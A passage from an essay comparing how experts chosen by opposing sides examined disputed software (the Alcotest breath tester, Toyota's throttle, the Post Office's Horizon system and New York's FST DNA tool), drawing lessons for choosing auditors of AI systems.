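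Payment at the end helps organisations that already have money. A group of volunteers would have to find perhaps $30,000 for an expert and risk never getting it back. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American advocacy group, says the timing of payment is also a barrier in state electricity and gas hearings, though it finds that funded intervenors often improve the evidence regulators rely on.

Late payment can also affect the expert's independence. A board usually awards costs according to how useful it found the intervenor's contribution, so a community that needs the money has a reason to choose an expert the board will like.

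## The same software examined by experts chosen by different sides

When a dispute over software reaches court, each side can usually choose its own expert, and the experts often examine the same program. Few people repeat a measurement at hearings about mines and pipelines, so court cases show more clearly what changes when a different side chooses the expert. Some of the most detailed records concern a breath tester, a car's throttle, a post office accounting system and a DNA program. In each case, a company or public body relied on software that the people it affected could not inspect, although none of these systems was a modern AI model.

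### A breath tester in New Jersey

Police in New Jersey use the Alcotest 7110 to estimate the alcohol in a driver's blood from a breath sample. Twenty people charged with drunk driving challenged its results, and the state's highest court asked a retired judge, acting as Special Master, to investigate. The maker, Draeger, refused to disclose the source code, the instructions its programmers had written. The Special Master held four months of hearings without the code and in February 2007 found the machine generally reliable. After Draeger joined the case, the court ordered a review of the code.

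In *State v. Chun* (2007), the New Jersey Supreme Court initially wanted a single company to examine the software in a breath-testing device made by Draeger. The defendants would propose the company and pay for its work, and Draeger could object. If the two sides couldn't agree, the Special Master would choose. They didn't agree, and the Special Master told the court he was not well equipped to choose, so the court let each side pick and pay its own firm. A regulator without technical staff could find it just as hard to appoint an AI auditor.

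The defendants chose Base One Technologies, and Draeger chose SysTest Labs. *Summary of the Software House Findings for the Source Code*, by Levow, one of the defence lawyers, says Base One found 19,400 potential errors and wanted the Alcotest out of use until the software had been properly reviewed. SysTest agreed that the code followed no defined standard, but found no sign that anyone had written it to distort results. Levow says SysTest looked only for malicious code. In a press release carried by Police1, *Report from NJ Supreme Court appointed special master confirms scientific reliability*, Draeger said SysTest had "validated" the software and called SysTest an independent third-party expert, without mentioning that Draeger had chosen it.

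The two firms largely agreed about how untidy the code was but disagreed about whether untidy code gives wrong answers. Base One's error count did little to settle that, since much of it seems to have come from Lint, a program that flags suspicious lines of code. Readers commenting on Schneier's *Software Problems with a Breath Alcohol Detector* pointed out that Lint is notorious for false alarms.

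They also noticed a mistake in one of Base One's main criticisms. The Alcotest averages its first two readings of a breath, then averages the result with the third reading, and so on. With four readings, the weights are 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so the last reading counts most, but Levow's summary says the first does. The court accepted the method because the air at the end of a breath comes from deepest in the lungs and best reflects the alcohol in the blood.

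Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, identified the only fault that the court thought could produce a wrong result. The machine measures each breath twice, with infrared light and with a fuel cell. If the first two breaths give very different readings, it requires a third breath, which makes six readings in total. The programmer had left room for only four, so the program could lose the second fuel-cell reading.

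Suppose the first breath gives readings of 0.110 and 0.111, the second 0.080 and 0.079, and the third 0.082 and 0.081. The first breath is too far from the others to count. The machine should report the lowest remaining reading, 0.079, and drop the last digit to give 0.07, below the legal limit of 0.08. If it loses that reading, it reports 0.08, which is enough to convict. The court estimated that up to 5% of people might ordinarily need a third breath.

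Both firms also missed a correction for aging fuel cells, which tend to read low. The program could raise the fuel-cell result by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared result. If the infrared reading was 0.088 and the fuel cell's was 0.080, for example, the program could report 0.082 for the fuel cell. Draeger had promoted the two measurements as completely independent. Although both firms had every reason to be thorough, the correction came to light only when Brian Shaffer, the Draeger programmer responsible for the code, mentioned it near the end of his testimony.

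In *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that the Alcotest was reliable under certain conditions. Draeger had to fix the lost reading and turn back on an error detector that Base One had also reported as disabled. The state had to recalibrate the machines every six months instead of every year. The court dismissed the other errors Base One reported as stylistic or theoretical. Schwartz (2024) writes in *When Disciplines Disagree* that the court found the device inadmissible, but the court excluded only some results, such as pairs of readings that were too far apart.

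The parties also asked the court to appoint an independent firm to review future versions of the software, but the court declined. By 2013 defence lawyers had returned to court, claiming that the state had not revised the software as ordered. The court rejected that challenge too, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013).

The Alcotest's most damaging failure was in its calibration. A police coordinator had calibrated machines without checking the temperature of the test solutions against a certified thermometer, which made more than 20,000 results unreliable. The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled on those tests in 2018. Even a perfect review of the source code could not have found the calibration error, whoever had chosen the reviewer.

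### Toyota's throttle

In 2009 and 2010, reports of Toyota cars speeding up on their own led to recalls for sticking pedals and for floor mats that trapped the accelerator. Many drivers suspected the electronic throttle, which uses software to control how much air enters the engine. Engineering consultants hired by Toyota found no electronic cause. At Congress's request, the road safety regulator, NHTSA, then brought in NASA engineers.

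The study took ten months and produced a 177-page report, NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), with a separate 134-page appendix on the software. The team included software experts in California and hardware engineers in Maryland, according to NASA Tech Briefs' *CodeSonar, Coverity Prevent, and Uno software* (2011), named after three of the tools used to search the code for faults. The team found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations, but cautioned that this did not prove the system could not cause one.

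The public heard a stronger claim. The heading of Quality Digest's *Results from NHTSA-NASA Study of Toyota Acceleration Problem* (2011), a reprint of the government's press release, says Toyota vehicles had "no electronic flaws" capable of causing high-speed unintended acceleration. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that had worked for lawyers suing Toyota, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how the investigators reached their conclusions.

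The best-known rival examination came in a lawsuit over a 2007 crash in Oklahoma that badly injured the driver of a 2005 Camry and killed her passenger. Michael Barr, a software engineer retained by the plaintiffs, led a team that spent well over a year examining Toyota's code in a guarded room. At the 2013 trial, he told the jury that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop one of the program's tasks and leave the throttle open. Some of the safety checks depended on the same task, so they could fail with it.

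Barr also said that Toyota had told NASA the processor's memory could detect and correct such errors, and that in this model it could not. If he was right, NASA had ruled out a kind of failure based on a false statement by the company it was investigating. A regulator had chosen NASA, and NASA had the code, but it still depended on Toyota for facts about the hardware.

The jury awarded $3 million in damages and found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. Toyota settled before the jury could add punitive damages. The verdict doesn't prove that software caused the crash, because a civil jury only has to find this more likely than not, and the failure Barr described would have left no trace in the car. In 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion over misleading statements to the public about pedals and floor mats, not software.

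The regulator asked NASA whether electronics could explain a large number of complaints, while the plaintiffs needed Barr to explain one crash. A rare software fault might cause a few accidents even if drivers' mistakes and floor mats caused nearly all the others, so the two investigations contradict each other less than the headlines suggest.

### Horizon

Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the sub-postmaster who ran the branch usually had to make up the difference. The Post Office also prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. Many of them said Horizon was wrong.

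In 2010 Rod Ismay, a Post Office manager, wrote an internal report defending the system. He advised against commissioning an independent review, partly because the Post Office would have to disclose the review in court and any sign of doubt could halt prosecutions. He later told the public inquiry that his managers had asked him for reasons to be confident, not a balanced investigation.

Under continued pressure from Members of Parliament, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants, in 2012. The MPs and the sub-postmasters' campaign group both accepted the firm. Their approval gave it credibility, but the Post Office still paid it, controlled most of the documents and could end the contract.

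Second Sight's interim report in July 2013 found no evidence so far of system-wide problems. It did describe two bugs that the Post Office had told the firm about, which had affected 76 branches. As the firm became more critical, it had more trouble getting documents, and in 2015 one of its directors, Ian Henderson, told MPs that the Post Office had refused to hand over its prosecution files. The Post Office ended the contract that March. In its last report, a month later, Second Sight said Horizon could have contributed to some of the losses and criticised the Post Office's investigations.

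Meanwhile the Post Office had commissioned its own review from the accounting firm Deloitte. Deloitte studied documents and did not test the system, but in 2014 it warned that Fujitsu staff with special access might be able to change branch records. Sub-postmasters needed to know this because it meant somebody else could have altered their accounts. Although Deloitte had reported the problem to its client, the Post Office controlled who saw the report. It kept the report confidential and continued to deny publicly that anyone could change branch records.

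When 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office, the judge allowed each side one IT expert, Jason Coyne for the claimants and Robert Worden for the Post Office, according to the judgment published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026). The Post Office tried to limit the use of Henderson's evidence. It argued that he was really giving expert opinion and that the claimants already had an expert, according to Post Office Scandal's *Something for the weekend pre trial judgment on Second Sight evidence*.

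Court rules gave Coyne access to records that Second Sight had lacked. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors, but both experts eventually had it, along with more than 200,000 records of individual incidents. The Post Office Scandal Project's *Conduct of the Bates Litigation* (2021) discusses several problems with the disclosure, some of them attributable to Fujitsu.

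Coyne used the records to show that bugs had caused false shortfalls. Worden acknowledged the bugs but considered the system robust, and calculated that the bugs could explain very little of the disputed money. The Post Office likewise focused its opening argument on how likely and how extensive errors were.

This argument can sound convincing and still be unfair to the accused. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce accounts once a month, and Horizon gets 99.99% of them right. It would still create about 14 false shortfalls a year. If 30 sub-postmasters a year stole enough to cause similar shortfalls, almost a third of the 44 people under suspicion would be innocent. Worden's approach, which starts from all of Horizon's transactions, is useful to the Post Office's finance department, but a sub-postmaster facing trial needs to know how often a shortfall like theirs is false.

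In December 2019 the judge preferred Coyne's evidence and rejected Worden's calculations. He found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust and that Fujitsu could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, concluded that a party needs a realistic case supported by careful evidence. Green had led the sub-postmasters' legal team.

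The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024. In the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, the public inquiry concluded that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors. Yet the Post Office had maintained that the system's data was always accurate.

### DNA software in New York

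DNA from a crime scene often comes from several people, which can make it hard to tell whether a suspect was one of them. New York City's crime laboratory wrote the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to calculate a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed to it, divided by its probability if the suspect did not.

In a federal gun case against Kevin Johnson, FST produced ratios of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other. Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017) interprets the lower figure to mean that the DNA was 156 times more likely than not to include Johnson's. That is true only if the odds were even before anyone looked at the DNA. If other evidence put the odds at 1 to 1,000, a ratio of 156 would raise the probability to only about 13%. An error that moved the ratio from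 20 to 156 could therefore matter a great deal in a borderline case.

The laboratory used FST in more than 1,300 criminal cases. For over five years, judges refused defence requests to have an expert examine the code, even one sworn to secrecy. In 2016, in Johnson's case, Judge Valerie Caproni became the first to order the laboratory to hand over the code. The defence gave it to Nathaniel Adams, an engineer at a private forensics firm.

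Adams found a function that the laboratory had not disclosed, which could drop some of the DNA data from the calculation. According to Pacific Standard's *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases*, he concluded that FST's accuracy "should be seriously questioned". A former member of the state commission that had approved the method said he had been wrong to approve it. The laboratory defended its work but had already switched to another program, STRmix.

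Caproni's order barred Adams from discussing the code with anyone outside the case, although the same function might have affected other defendants. According to ProPublica, Johnson's lawyer told the judge that the criticism applied to every result FST had ever produced. ProPublica asked Caproni to lift the order and published the code after she did so in October 2017.

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accuser*, then measured the function's effect. The function dropped data in 104 of 439 samples, or 23.7%, and pushed results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample. Adams was a co-author, so this was not an independent check of his work. But the code was published, so anyone could run it and dispute the count, which was impossible with the original secret review.

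### How courts decide who sees the code

Judges don't usually order this kind of access. Schwartz finds that American courts overwhelmingly side with forensic scientists over software experts, even on questions about software. In a Minnesota case, a computer science professor who reviewed STRmix reported that its developers had no formal specification of what the program should do, and that no independent party had inspected the code. The government didn't call anyone with formal computer science credentials to respond, but the court still admitted the evidence.

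The main argument against disclosure is that scientists should judge a program by its results. Mark Perlin, who developed the DNA program TrueAllele, says scientists test software on real data and don't read its source code. The New Jersey court found considerable merit in this view. If a breath tester always measures a known solution correctly, how its software works may hardly matter.

Such tests work well for faults that affect most results, but the lost reading in the Alcotest changed the reported result only when a person gave a third breath and the second fuel-cell reading was the lowest that counted. A laboratory could run thousands of ordinary tests without producing that combination. Someone who reads the code can see that six readings don't fit into four places, and then design a test to check what happens.

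Trade secrets are the other common objection. Schwartz suggests that courts make access to the code a condition for using a program's results as evidence, and let the developer decide whether to accept. The Special Master in New Jersey at first took a milder approach and concluded that he could count Draeger's refusal against the machine, which gave Draeger a reason to cooperate without forcing it to.

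Some judges have become more willing to order disclosure. A New Jersey appeal court granted a defendant access to TrueAllele's code in 2021. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) points out that TrueAllele had never faced such scrutiny, while reviews of two competitors, FST and STRmix, had led to the discovery or admission of errors. STRmix's makers acknowledged bugs that affected 60 cases in Australia. Schwartz credits a defendant's review of the code with finding the STRmix error, but The Markup doesn't say who found it. Schwartz's account supports giving defendants access, while The Markup's could equally support trusting developers to check their own work.

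An AI auditor would gain less from reading code, because a neural network's behaviour depends mostly on billions of learned numbers that no one can read as instructions. Fault records would be more useful. Coyne won the Horizon case largely with Fujitsu's fault reports, and AI developers keep comparable records of failed tests and incidents.

### Differences that come from access and from the selector

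| System and examiner | Chosen by | Access | Time | Main finding | Later judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcotest: SysTest and Geller | Draeger | Source code | Months | No deliberate distortion; one real bug | Court agreed |
| Alcotest: Base One | Defendants | Same source code | About four months | 19,400 potential errors | Court dismissed most, but ordered the error detector turned back on |
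| Toyota: NASA | Regulator | Code, cars and Toyota's explanations | Ten months | No evidence of an electronic cause | Disputed |
| Toyota: Barr | Plaintiffs | Code, in a guarded room | Well over a year | Software could hold the throttle open | Jury agreed; no proof from the car |
| Horizon: Second Sight | Post Office, with MPs' and campaigners' agreement | Documents, with important files withheld | Under three years | No system-wide fault at first; later, possible cause of losses | Later concerns proved right |
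| Horizon: Deloitte | Post Office | Documents only | Months | Fujitsu might be able to alter records | Right |
| Horizon: Worden | Post Office | Fault records, through the court | Until the 2019 trial | Robust; errors rare | Judge rejected his calculations |
| Horizon: Coyne | Sub-postmasters | Same fault records | Until the 2019 trial | Bugs caused false shortfalls | Judge agreed |
| FST: Adams | Defence | Source code, under a secrecy order | Order in 2016, code public in 2017 | Hidden function dropped data | Published code confirmed it; effect varies by case |

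The Alcotest case comes closest to holding access constant, because both firms had the same code. The defendants' firm raised far more concerns. Adversarial allegiance could explain this, but so could lawyers choosing a firm known for strict standards or giving it a broader question. The firm on Draeger's side was right more often. It also reported the bug that most damaged that side's case, so choosing an expert did not guarantee favorable findings.

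Coyne and Worden also had much the same evidence, and this time the affected people's expert was right. The two cases give no reason to automatically believe either the company's expert or the affected people's. In both cases, though, a second expert could challenge the first one's reasoning in public. The advocates model predicts this benefit, provided both sides can find the evidence.

Access to the code explains the FST case better than who chose the expert. Any competent reader of the code could have found the undisclosed function, and an expert sent by a regulator probably would have. The state commission's approval of the method did not reveal it. The defence contributed persistence. Its clients had the most to lose, so it kept asking for five years after other bodies were satisfied.

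Second Sight and Coyne show how much access can affect what similar investigators find. Sub-postmasters trusted both, and both suspected that Horizon was at fault, but only Coyne had a court that could compel disclosure. If Second Sight had had the error log and the incident records in 2013, it might have reached Coyne's conclusions six years before he did. Second Sight's client could also dismiss it, which may explain some of the difference.

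The examiners of Toyota's software differed in who chose them, how much time and information they had, and what question they had to answer. The public record isn't enough to determine whether Barr's longer review uncovered what NASA missed, or whether his clients' needs led him to give too much weight to an unlikely failure.

### Disputes that never reach court

Court judgments make experts chosen by opposing sides seem to disagree more often than they do. Suppose pairs of these experts examine 1,000 programs and agree about 950 of them. If they agree that a program is sound, the person suing will probably give up, and if they agree that it is faulty, the company will probably settle. Only the other 50 are likely to reach trial, so someone who reads the judgments would think the experts almost always disagree.

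Reviews that find no faults are especially easy to miss. If Adams had found FST's code sound, the defence would have had no reason to file his report, and his review might never have become public. The public record can't show how often experts chosen by defendants look for faults and find none. Companies can also keep unwelcome reviews to themselves, as the Post Office did with Deloitte's.

Other faults stay hidden because nobody can afford to look for them. The sub-postmasters settled their case for £57.75 million, but about £46 million went on costs, including payment to the investors who funded the lawsuit. A single sub-postmaster accused of stealing £20,000 could not have paid for Coyne's work. Courts also refuse most requests for source code, so the programs experts have examined are not a representative sample of those in use.

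A fairer test would start with programs that nobody had complained about. A state could pick twenty at random from those its courts or agencies already use and plant a few known faults in copies of each. It could then give the same code, records and time to three examiners, one chosen by the developer, one by a regulator and one by a group representing the people affected. Comparing how many planted faults each examiner found, and how many working parts each wrongly reported as faulty, would show more about how the selector affects the findings than another famous trial would.
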